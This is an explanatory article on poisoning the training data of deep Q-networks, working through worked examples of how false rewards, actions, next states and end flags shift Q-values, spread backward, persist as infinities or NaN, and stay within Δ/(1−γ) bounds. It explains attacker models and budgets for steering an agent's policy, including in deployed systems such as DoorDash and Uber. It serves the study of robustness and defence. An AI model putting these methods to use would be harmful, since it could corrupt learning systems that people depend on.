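# Training-data poisoning of deep Q-networks: how corrupted rewards and transitions spread through value learning

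## How a deep Q-network learns and how its training data can be corrupted

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each available action. It is a method of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions, without being given the right answers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their network received screen images and the score, and it outperformed an expert human player on three of seven Atari games.

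Training-data poisoning means corrupting the records from which a deep Q-network (DQN) learns. A DQN computes part of every training label from its own current estimates, so an error in its estimate for one situation can enter the label for another. By contrast, when a spam filter trains on labels that people assigned beforehand, a false label does not change the others.

### States, policies and Q-values

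Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses an MDP small enough to work out by hand. Its five states lie in a row. The agent can move left or right, and stays put if it hits the wall at the left end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right end gives 1. We label the states 1, 2, 3, 4 and G, and assume that the step into G gives a reward of 1, without the −0.1, and ends the episode.

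The discounted return is the sum of the rewards from a given step on, with each reward multiplied by one more factor of γ than the one before: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, walking right from state 3 returns −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then always choosing the best one. The chain's Q-values are listed below with each state's action gap, the difference between the Q-values of its best and second-best actions.

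| State | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.312 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.458 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.380 |

Each entry follows from its neighbours, because the value of a step is its reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. That relation is the Bellman equation, in which the expectation E runs over the possible next states s′:

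$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

### From a table to a network

Q-learning finds these numbers without knowing the MDP's probabilities. It starts from a table of guesses and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the bootstrapped target. The target minus the current estimate Q(s, a) is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. At the end of an episode there is no next action, so the target is just r.

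Suppose the table holds 0 everywhere and α is 0.5. On the agent's first walk to the right, the entry for moving right in state 3 drops to −0.05, and the one in state 4 rises to 0.5 when the agent reaches the goal. On the second walk, the target in state 3 is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the TD error is 0.40 and the entry rises to 0.15. The goal's reward now affects the entry for state 3, although state 3 is not next to the goal.

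If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table settles at a fixed point, the set of Q-values that the update no longer changes on average. If the records are true, these values solve the Bellman equation. If someone falsifies the rewards by a constant rule, the table settles just as reliably, but at the solution for a different MDP, one with the falsified rewards.

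The update also uses the estimated value of the best next action, whether or not the agent took that action. Q-learning can therefore learn from records that another policy produced, such as an older version of the agent or a human operator. This means that many parties can handle the records before training.

A table works for four states. It cannot hold a row for every possible stack of four 84-by-84-pixel images, which is the input that Mnih and colleagues used. A DQN replaces the table with a network whose weights θ turn a state into one Q-value per action. Training lowers the average squared TD error, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes in the form now usual:

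$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma(1-d)\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right]$$

Here d is 1 if the episode ended with this step and 0 otherwise. The replay buffer stores past transitions, and the learner draws random training batches from it so that a batch isn't made up of nearly identical consecutive moments. In the standard Atari set-up, the learner uses each transition eight times on average, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). The target network, with weights θ⁻, is an older copy of the Q-network. It computes the targets and changes only at intervals, so that the targets do not shift with every training step.

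### What each field of a record does

One training record, a transition, has five fields: state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and end flag d. Each field enters the update at a different place. To show what happens when one is wrong, this example uses the chain's step from state 3 to state 4, with a table of Q-values that are already correct. The true record gives a target of 0.80, which equals the current Q-value, so the update changes nothing. Each of the other rows changes one field of that record.

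| False field | Record (s, a, r, s′, d) | Target | Entry that moves | Its correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, right, −0.1, 4, 0 | 0.80 | Right in 3 | 0.80 |
| State | 1, right, −0.1, 4, 0 | 0.80 | Right in 1 | 0.46 |
| Action | 3, left, −0.1, 4, 0 | 0.80 | Left in 3 | 0.46 |
| Reward | 3, right, +0.4, 4, 0 | 1.30 | Right in 3 | 0.80 |
| Next state | 3, right, −0.1, 1, 0 | 0.31 | Right in 3 | 0.80 |
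| End flag | 3, right, −0.1, 4, 1 | −0.10 | Right in 3 | 0.80 |

The state and action do not appear in the target, but they determine which Q-value is moved toward it, so a false action credits one action with the results of another. Adding 0.5 to the reward raises the target by 0.5. The next state affects the target only through the learner's estimate of the value of the best action there, multiplied by γ, and the end flag determines whether that term is included. In the last row, the target falls by 0.9 with no change to the reward. An attacker who could change only rewards would have to lower the reward by 0.9 to get the same result. A limit on reward changes therefore does little to limit how far an attacker can move the target by changing the other fields.

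Real records often don't follow this format exactly. Schaul and colleagues store a discount for each step instead of the flag, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes Horizon, a Facebook platform that trained a DQN to decide whether to send or drop a notification. Horizon logs business measurements instead of a reward, and computes the reward at training time as their weighted sum. A false reward can therefore come from a bad measurement or a bad weight, and a bad weight affects every record.

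### Poisoning a learner and deceiving a finished policy

Training-time poisoning corrupts the data an agent learns from, which distorts its Q-values. A test-time attack leaves the learned Q-values unchanged and gives the trained agent false observations. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes an attacker who intercepts the agent's observations and alters them just enough that the agent ranks a different action highest. That agent acts correctly again once the interference stops, whereas a poisoned agent continues to act badly even when its observations are accurate.

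An attack counts as poisoning if it corrupts the data an agent is learning from, so an agent that keeps training after release can still be poisoned. Altering the agent's input images is also poisoning if it happens during training, because the altered images go into the replay buffer. The attack in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) is harder to classify. It is called a test-time attack, but its victim adapts to a task by reading a record of its own recent steps and rewards, so false rewards still corrupt what it learns from.

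### What an attacker can change, know and spend

Behzadan and Munir list five points of entry for an attacker: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuators that carry out actions. Their running example is a self-driving car. A laser that blinds the camera falsifies s and s′. If the car's reward depends on its distance from a destination, a fake GPS signal falsifies r. An attacker who controls the actuators can make the car take a different action from the one recorded. An attacker who can write to the replay buffer can alter any field or insert transitions that never happened.

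An attacker can gain access much more easily when rewards come from the public. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that uses a user's mood as its reward, so a user who responds to a friendly greeting with feigned anger adds a false reward to the training data. An attacker can also leave every reward value unchanged but delay it, so that it is recorded with a later action.

Attackers also differ in what they know. One who knows nothing can still flip the sign of rewards at random. One who knows the environment can work out in advance which false reward to attach to each combination of s, a and s′. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' analysis knows the whole MDP, the learning algorithm and, at every step, the learner's current Q-values. An attack that uses those Q-values is adaptive, and one that depends only on the transition is non-adaptive. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning*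 uses "adaptive" more loosely, for any attack that draws on the agent's past interactions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites work on attackers who start without knowing how the environment behaves and must learn to attack by interacting with it.

The strongest attacker is more realistic in some systems than in others. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls complete knowledge of a deployed policy impractical. An attacker who can only click on things will rarely see the Q-values on a company's servers, and access to those values may well come with the ability to edit the replay buffer directly.

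An attacker's budget can be measured in several ways. The perturbation bound Δ is the most the attacker may change any single reward, though every record may be changed. The corruption fraction ε is the share of records the attacker may change, by any amount unless a limit is stated. In a buffer of a million transitions, Δ = 0.05 lets the attacker change every reward by up to 0.05, while ε = 0.001 permits a thousand changes of any size. A guarantee against one of these attackers does not carry over to the other. Zhang and colleagues also take time into account, scoring an attack by the number of steps during which the learner's Q-values do not produce the behaviour the attacker wants.

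A targeted attack tries to make the agent follow a policy the attacker has chosen, often in just a few states. In the chain, the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in state 1. The value of left must therefore exceed the value of right in that state, where the action gap is 0.146, the smallest of the four in the table above. An untargeted attack only has to make the agent perform worse or keep its training from converging.

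The attack also depends on whether the agent trains offline or online. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of records. Zhang and colleagues consider this the easier case for the attacker, who can study all the data at once. In online training, the attacker must decide what to corrupt as the data arrive, but false Q-values also change what the agent does next and therefore which records it collects. Online training also weakens a common defence. Behzadan and Munir observe that the main defence in supervised learning is to look for a shift in the distribution of the data, but a reinforcement learner's own exploration constantly shifts that distribution.

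### Corruption without an attacker

A wrong number affects the update in the same way whether it comes from an attack or an accident. A noisy sensor falsifies s and s′ much as a laser attack does. Bista lists three common programming mistakes in DQN code, one of which is adding a future value to the last step of an episode, where none exists.

Errors can also arise in how rewards are recorded and assigned to actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a system at the delivery company DoorDash that matches each logged decision with delivery times that become known later. The system averages these times over a region and gives every store there the same reward. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the credit for any single store's action noisy.

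Chance faults are milder than attacks in one respect, because nobody chooses the records where they do the most damage. A theorem that covers every possible change up to Δ also covers faults of that size, but an experiment with an attacker who reads the Q-values will overstate the damage from a chance fault such as a loose cable. Software errors fall somewhere between the two. The end-of-episode mistake, for example, occurs at the same point in every episode, so more data will not average it out.

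### Where DQN-style learners are in use

Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. Some of the documented applications are large. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, published in July 2025, describes a "DQN-like" network that helps match drivers to riders in more than 400 cities. The network learns the value of a driver being at a given place and time from logged trips, without the maximum over actions that a standard DQN uses, and Uber retrains it weekly. If its estimates drift from the average returns along recorded driver trajectories, the matching system relies on them less. That check should catch a badly trained network, but it would presumably be weaker against false trip records, which would distort the averages too.

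The DoorDash system makes hundreds of millions of decisions a day. Its network, trained offline with a variant of the DQN target, chooses among five multipliers between 0.8 and 1.2 that adjust how much an existing dispatch program favours speed or combining orders. The dispatch program still makes the assignments, so even a thoroughly poisoned policy could only influence them through multipliers in that range. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest periodically retrains a DQN on logged advertising campaigns and uses it to set the parameters of its automatic bidding. All these systems train in batches on logs from live operation. They fall between the offline and online cases because the data are fixed during each round of training, but the resulting policy affects the logs used in the next.

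Proposals are far more numerous. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2026) applies a DQN to charging stations in Rabat, and *Base Station Deployment under EMF constrain by Deep Reinforcement learning* (2026) uses one to place mobile-phone masts within limits on radiation exposure. Traffic lights are a common subject, as in *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026). *Sim2Signal* (2026) tests how well such controllers perform outside the simulator they were trained in.

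The review *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* describes deep Q-learning models for intensive care, including one for sepsis and dangerously low blood pressure. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes a DQN variant trained on data from 34,186 past operations to suggest fluids and blood-pressure drugs during surgery. The action field in that data holds the treatment physicians gave, so a dose charted incorrectly becomes a false action in the training data.

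## How one false reward spreads to other states

A false reward first changes one entry in the learner's table. Other entries change later, when the learner uses the wrong entry to compute targets for the steps that lead to it. This spread can be traced by hand in a chain of four states.

The four states, s1 to s4, form a chain. Each has one action, which leads to the next state or, from s4, to the end of the episode. All true rewards are 0, so any nonzero Q-value in the table is an error. The table starts out correct. The learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Each sweep updates the states in order from s4 back to s1. In the first sweep, the record of the step from s4 contains a false reward of 10. All later sweeps use true records.

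In the false sweep, the target for s4 is 10, so its entry rises halfway, to 5. The target for s3 is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its entry rises to 2.25. By the same arithmetic, s2 rises to 1.01 and s1 to 0.46.

| After | s4 | s3 | s2 | s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sweep | 5.00 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| 1 clean sweep | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.52 | 0.91 |
| 2 clean sweeps | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| 3 clean sweeps | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
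| 5 clean sweeps | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 10 clean sweeps | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

After two clean sweeps, the error at s4 has fallen to a quarter of its original size, but the error at s1 has grown to two and a half times its original size. After ten sweeps, the error at s1 is 26 times the error at s4. Someone who checked only the state where the false reward occurred would conclude that the damage was nearly gone.

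The whole table follows one formula. For a state d steps before s4, the error after n clean sweeps is

$$10\,\alpha\,(\alpha\gamma)^d\binom{n+d}{d}(1-\alpha)^n$$

Each step back along the chain multiplies the error by αγ, here 0.45, and n clean updates multiply it by (1 − α)ⁿ. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to divide n sweeps of waiting among the d + 1 states on the route. It is 1 at s4 and grows with n at every other state, so errors further back peak later. Eventually (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks faster than the coefficient grows, and all the errors decay toward zero.

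The order of updates strongly affects how fast the error spreads. If the learner swept forwards from s1, the first sweep would change only s4, and the error would need three more sweeps to reach s1. Rotinov (2019), in *Reverse Experience Replay*, proposed the backward order for deep Q-learning because it carries a rare true reward to the start of an episode in one pass, but it carries a false reward back just as fast. Rotinov left out the target network, whose older values would have cancelled the effect.

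The error also moves backwards when the learner draws its records at random. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) calculate how it spreads along a chain of two states in which the second starts with an error c. Their learner computes targets from a frozen copy of the table and refreshes the copy at intervals. If a fraction λ of a state's own error remains after each interval, the expected error in the first state after j intervals is jγ(1 − λ)λʲ⁻¹c. With λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and c = 5, the expected errors after the first three intervals are 2.25, 2.25 and 1.69, the same values that s3 takes above.

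### One-off and recurring errors

With a constant α, the more clean updates follow a one-off error, the less of it remains. A false reward in the last few episodes of training can therefore do more harm than a much larger one near the start. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, observed this with memory errors in a program learning to cross a small grid. They flipped random bits in its stored values during a single episode. Early faults at low error rates hardly affected the final success rate, while late faults at high rates degraded it quickly. Given enough further training, the program recovered even from faults in the 900th episode, though it needed about twice as many episodes when it used a table as when it used a neural network. These faults changed stored values directly, so they correspond to an error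 that has already entered the table.

Suppose instead that the reward of 10 appears in every sweep. Each sweep then starts a new wave of error like the one in the table, and the waves add up because the chain has only one action per state. The sum over all sweeps is 10 for s4, 9 for s3, 8.1 for s2 and 7.29 for s1. These are the correct Q-values for a different MDP, one whose last step gives a reward of 10, so more data of the same kind will never change them.

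Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, proved that Q-learning converges in this way if the false reward for each state and action is bounded and stays the same throughout training, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. They call such attacks "stealthy" because a false reward that never changes creates no inconsistency for the learner to detect.

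Many cases fall in between. If one in ten records of the last step is false, the average reward error is 1, and with a shrinking step size the chain's values settle at a tenth of those above. Even a single false record can be used repeatedly. If an offline learner has a hundred records of the step from s4 and one is false, it will draw the false reward of 10 in about one in a hundred draws of that step for as long as it trains, so the average reward error is 0.1. Whether an error counts as one-off therefore depends on how often the learner uses the record, and an attacker may have to write that record only once.

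### How far a recurring error shifts each value

For a fixed policy there is an exact formula for the shift. Let q be the list of Q-values for the actions that the policy takes, one for each state, and r the list of expected true rewards for those actions. The matrix P gives the probability that the policy moves the agent from one state to another in a single step. The end of the episode has no row or column in P, so the row for s4 contains only zeros. The Bellman equation for the policy is q = r + γPq, and solving it for q gives

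$$q = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$$

where I is the identity matrix. Now let h be the list of average reward errors, so that the records contain r + h in place of r. The table settles at (I − γP)⁻¹(r + h), and subtracting the correct values leaves

$$\tilde q - q = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}h = h + \gamma Ph + \gamma^2P^2h + \dots$$

In each term of the series, the entry of Pᵏ for states i and j is the probability that an agent now in i will be in j after k steps. Multiplying each probability by γᵏ and adding the results over all k gives the expected number of visits to j, with later visits counting for less. A Q-value therefore shifts by this discounted number of visits to each corrupted state times the reward error there, summed over all corrupted states, whatever the true rewards are.

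In the four-state chain, an agent at s1 visits s4 once, three steps later, so the discounted count is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the shift is 7.29. If s2 led to s3 only half the time and otherwise ended the episode, the count would halve and the value of s1 would shift by 3.65. A corrupted state that the policy rarely reaches therefore does little harm elsewhere. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a related result for simulated runs: an error ε in the estimated value at the final step k adds γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t.

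Huang and Zhu derived the formula for costs that a learner minimises and extended it to actions the policy does not take. In terms of rewards, the value of such an action shifts by its own reward error plus γ times the expected shift in the next state's value. These results hold only while the policy stays the same. If the false rewards change the highest-ranked action in any state, P changes too, and the calculation must be redone for the new policy.

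Loops make the shift larger because the agent returns to the corrupted state. If s4 led back to s1 instead of to the end, the agent would pass through s4 every fourth step. The shift at s4 would be 10 × (1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + …) = 29.1, and at s1 it would be 21.2. The tightest loop is an action that leaves the agent in the same state, which multiplies the shift there by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This factor is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, and it also appears in Huang and Zhu's worst-case bound.

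The five-state chain from the previous section contains such a loop, because an agent that moves left in state 1 hits the wall and stays there. Suppose an attacker adds a fixed amount to the reward for every collision. If that amount is less than 0.146, the action gap in state 1, the value of moving left rises by the same amount and the agent still moves right. Above 0.146, the best plan is to hit the wall forever, and every further 0.01 of false reward adds 0.1 to the value of moving left. With 0.2 added, moving left in state 1 is worth (−0.1 + 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, up from 0.31. Moving left in state 2 is then worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.8, more than the 0.62 for moving right, so the agent turns around there too, although the attacker changed no reward in state 2. In state 3, moving right is still better, at 0.80 compared with 0.62 for moving left.

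Some methods add up the recorded rewards of several steps before using an estimate, so a reward reaches earlier states in fewer updates. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), using blocks of m steps reduces the factor by which estimation errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γᵐ). But a recurring false reward is part of the sum of rewards, so under a fixed policy it shifts the final values by the same amount however the learner divides up the steps.

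### High errors spread and low errors persist

When a state has several actions, an error that raises an action's value can change the target more than a similar error that lowers one, because the target uses the maximum. In state 3 of the five-state chain, moving right is worth 0.80 and moving left 0.46. If an error raises the value of moving left to 5, the maximum becomes 5, and the target for moving right in state 2 rises by 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.78. If an error of similar size lowers the value of moving right to −5, the maximum falls only to 0.46, the value of moving left. The target in state 2 then drops by 0.31, which is γ times the action gap. If an error lowers the value of moving left instead, nothing upstream changes.

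Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, proved separate convergence guarantees for errors above and below the correct values. The guaranteed rate for high errors is never faster than the rate for low errors, and it can be slower. Lee's smallest example has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state with a reward of 0. The learner updates the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05. The first action's estimated value starts 20 too low, and the second's starts 1 too high. On average, the low error is gone after about 70 updates, while the high error takes nearly 1,400 updates to halve.

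This happens because the high value is the maximum, so it is used to compute its own target. When the learner updates the second action, the target is 0.9 times the inflated value, so the update can correct only a tenth of the error. The low value's error does not affect its own target, which comes from the other action. Lee notes that the guarantees are upper bounds, so an actual run may not show the difference. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different proof. The leading term of its bound on overestimation is larger than the corresponding term for underestimation by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.99.

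Lee's analysis assumes that the learner samples each action at a fixed rate, whatever its value. An online agent chooses what to try next, which has the opposite effect. It tries actions with falsely high values more often and corrects those values with the true rewards it receives, but it may never try actions with falsely low values, so those errors remain. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this the hot stove effect and shows that the bias remains even when the learner samples the worse-looking option less often rather than avoiding it completely.

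In the five-state chain, one false reward can take many correct ones to overcome. Suppose the table starts with correct values, α = 0.5, and the agent always takes the action with the highest value. A single false reward of 10 for hitting the wall in state 1 raises the value of moving left there from 0.31 to 5.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. Each collision returns it to state 1, where the inflated value feeds into its own update and therefore shrinks slowly. After 29 more collisions, the value of moving left falls below that of moving right, and the agent leaves.

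If one false reward of −10 occurs on the step into the goal, the value of moving right in state 4 drops from 1 to −4.5, and the agent turns back. Each step it wanders gives a reward of −0.1, so wandering forever has a total discounted value of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. Every alternative therefore stays above −4.5, and the agent never enters the goal again. A learner that acts at random a tenth of the time would still step into the goal on about one visit in 20 to state 4. At most four such steps, or about 80 visits, would restore the right ranking.

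*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes the same failure in bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options and there are no states. A small amount of corruption can make standard algorithms discard the best option. Exploration is the natural remedy. When Wan and colleagues had their program explore more after a sudden drop in reward, nearly all one-off faults before episode 800 became harmless.

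Whether overestimation or underestimation does more harm depends on the environment. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) tested both in a small MDP with a region of random rewards. Overestimation drew the agent into the region, which helped when the region was valuable and hurt when it was poor. Underestimation had the opposite effects. Visiting a state does not always correct an overestimate, because the visit supplies a true reward but the rest of the target still comes from the learner's estimates of what follows, which may also be wrong. *DisCor* (2020) reports that such errors can accumulate and deprive even online Q-learning of corrective feedback. In offline training, the agent's preferences don't affect the data, so a falsely high value attracts no new records, but it still spreads to other states through the maximum in the target.

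### An infinite value in a traffic controller

All the errors so far were finite. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate hardware faults in devices running Q-learning, and some of these faults left an infinite value in the Q-table. Computer arithmetic includes infinity as a special value. It also includes NaN ("not a number"), which is the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity.

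One of Slooff and colleagues' test systems controlled the traffic lights at a simulated four-way intersection. Its table had 512 entries, for 256 combinations of queue lengths and two signal phases, and the reward was the change in accumulated waiting time. The controller started from a trained table and kept learning, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The researchers let a single positive infinity enter the table during the first episode and did not interfere again. Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, a 148-fold increase, and the average queue grew from about 7 vehicles to 35. Neither measure improved during the rest of the 100-episode run. The result was consistent across three repeats, while an undisturbed controller stayed at about 133 seconds.

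Averaging cannot remove an infinite value. Each update keeps 90% of the old entry and adds 10% of the target, and 90% of infinity is still infinity. A finite error shrinks by a tenth with each update if the targets are correct, so even the largest number that the device's 32-bit format can hold would fall below 1 after about 840 updates. Discounting doesn't help either, since 0.99 times infinity is also infinite. In the four-state chain, a finite error faded as it travelled, but an infinite one stays infinite and needs only one update at each step to spread. The controller keeps choosing the entry with a falsely high value, and those visits usually correct it, but they cannot correct an infinite one.

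The infinity nevertheless stayed within about 20 of the table's 512 entries, just under 4%, and reached about 13 of them within 200 updates. An infinite value spreads only to states from which the controller moves into an affected one, and the gridlocked controller kept returning to the same few combinations of long queues. The corrupted entries were the ones it was using, so the corrupted share of the table is a poor measure of the damage.

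A value of negative infinity, by contrast, makes the controller avoid one action in one state, but does not affect the maximum as long as another action in that state has a finite value. This is the most extreme case of the asymmetry between high and low errors.

Slooff and colleagues also tested a version that keeps three copies of the table and takes a majority vote on each entry after updating it. In 200 attempts to corrupt the traffic controller's updates, 72 produced a fault, and the vote corrected all of them. The other 128 halted the device, which is easy to notice. The test recorded only that a fault had occurred, so it does not establish that any of the 72 was an infinity, and it did not measure traffic. This kind of redundancy offers little protection against reward poisoning, because the device reads each reward once and uses it for all three copies. A false finite reward therefore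 produces three identical wrong entries, which pass the vote. An infinite reward would not persist, because the voting code never treats non-finite values as equal and would reset the entry to 0 at its next update. A check that rejects infinite and NaN values before they are stored should keep them out of an ordinary table too, though Slooff and colleagues did not test one.

The contrast between finite and non-finite errors was just as sharp in learners that compute Q-values as a weighted sum of features. In a task of crossing a 4-by-4 grid, Slooff and colleagues replaced one weight at a time with a wrong value and gave the learner up to 600 episodes to find an optimal policy again. The finite values ranged up to 10³⁰ in size. The table counts only cases where the wrong weight had changed the policy.

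| Features | Recovered from a finite value | Recovered from infinity or NaN |
|---|---|---|
| 16, one for each square | 23 of 23 | 2 of 30 |
| 8, shared between squares | 26 of 56 | 4 of 29 |
| 4, shared between squares | 35 of 48 | 4 of 25 |

With one feature per square, the learner is equivalent to a table, and half of its recoveries took three episodes or fewer. Recovery was less reliable with shared features, but sharing may not be the cause, because the three experiments also used different maps and step sizes. The infinities in these learners soon turned into NaN because the update rule adds a multiple of the TD error, which is infinity minus infinity when the target and the current estimate are both infinite. Any comparison with NaN counts as false, so the learner stops choosing the affected action, unless that action is the default that the program compares the others against. In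 that case the learner always chooses it, and the NaN spreads to all the weights.

The DQN in the study had only 340 weights and learned the same kind of grid task. Slooff and colleagues disturbed a single training step at an early, middle or late point in training. At each point, between 29% and 35% of the trials left at least one weight wrong, and the most damaging trial turned all 340 weights into NaN. Those extreme results came from a search of thousands of trials, so they do not indicate how often a random fault would be so destructive. Slooff and colleagues did not test whether the network could recover, but more training cannot repair a NaN weight, because adding any correction to NaN gives NaN. Recovery would require restoring an earlier saved copy or retraining from scratch.

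## How far small, bounded reward changes can move values and policies

The formula in the previous section gives the exact shift in each Q-value, but it requires knowing every reward error. A defender usually knows much less, perhaps only that no single reward is off by more than the perturbation bound Δ. This section explains how far errors within that bound can move the values at worst, and when they can change what the agent does.

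### A limit on the shift in values

Huang and Zhu studied attacks in which a given action in a given state always carries the same false reward. Q-learning still converges under such an attack, and they proved that each Q-value it converges to differs from its correct value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest change to any reward and γ is the discount factor.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q* be the correct table, Q̃ the table that the learner settles on, and D the largest difference between them in any entry. Each table satisfies a Bellman equation, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

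$$\tilde Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)=\big[\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')-\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The first bracket is at most Δ in size. No entry moves by more than D, so the maximum over entries doesn't either, and the last term is at most γD. Both bounds hold for every entry, including the one with the largest difference, so D ≤ Δ + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ Δ/(1 − γ).

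With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the limit on the change in values is 1. In a game whose only reward is 1 for winning, that is as much as the win is worth. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, named the theorem "No Butterfly Effect" because a tiny change in the rewards cannot cause an enormous change in the values. The name somewhat overstates the result when γ is 0.99, since the limit is then a hundred times the reward change. They also proved a bound with the same factor for learners that estimate the values of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features. In that bound, the reward and value errors are root-mean-square averages over the states that the policy visits.

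An attacker who watches the learner can vary the false rewards depending on the current Q-values. A collision with the wall might earn a high reward at one point in training and a low one later, and the learner might then never converge. Zhang and colleagues proved that the limit on how far the Q-values can move still holds. Their proof adds two imaginary learners that start with the same Q-table as the real one and go through the same states and actions with the same step sizes. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ.

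Suppose that, at some step, every entry in the upper learner's table is at least as high as the real learner's. Both learners update the same entry, replacing it with a weighted average of the old entry and the target. The upper learner's old entry, reward and maximum next-state value are all at least as high as the real learner's, so its new entry is too. Since the tables start out equal, the upper learner's entries are never lower than the real learner's, and the same reasoning shows that the lower learner's are never higher. The two imaginary learners face consistent falsification, so they converge, and their fixed points lie within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct values. The real table therefore eventually stays between those fixed points, to within an arbitrarily small margin, even if it never settles. The theorem assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and that its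 step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

Zhang and colleagues describe the limits as tight, which is true of tasks that never end. An attacker can reach the upper limit in such tasks by adding Δ to every reward, because the extra amounts add up forever, as in the tightest loop of the previous section. Tasks that end have fewer rewards to falsify. In the five-state chain, moving right in state 4 ends the episode, so the value of that move can shift by at most Δ, although the theorem allows 10Δ with γ = 0.9. If an attacker may change a few rewards by any amount, Δ is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the shift.

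### Why values drift and policies jump

Learned values change gradually as rewards change, but the policy changes abruptly because it picks one action from a list. In the five-state chain, the policy switches actions when the amount added to the reward for hitting the wall passes 0.146, as shown in the previous section. If an attacker adds 0.147 instead of 0.145, the learned value of moving left in state 1 rises by only 0.013, but the agent's true return from that state drops from 0.458 to −1.

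Huang and Zhu's 2020 chapter has a short proof that an arbitrarily small change in Q-values can switch the greedy policy from any policy to any other. It uses one table of Q-values for each of the two policies. Every entry is 1, except that the action the policy chooses in each state has the value 1 + ε/2. No entry differs between the tables by more than ε/2, yet the two policies may disagree in every state.

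That is less alarming than it sounds, because a real task has its own Q-values, and these may lie a long way from the nearest tie. What protects the agent is the action gap. Suppose the best action in a state beats some alternative by a gap g. The attacker can lower the best action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the alternative's by at most the same amount. The order must therefore survive if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is less than g, or

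$$\Delta<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

If Δ is below this threshold for the smallest action gap in the whole task, the agent eventually learns the correct policy in every state. An attacker with a particular target policy has to reverse the ranking of the correct and target actions in every state where the two policies differ. If Δ is below the threshold for the largest gap among those states, the attack fails in at least one of them, although the agent may still make mistakes in others.

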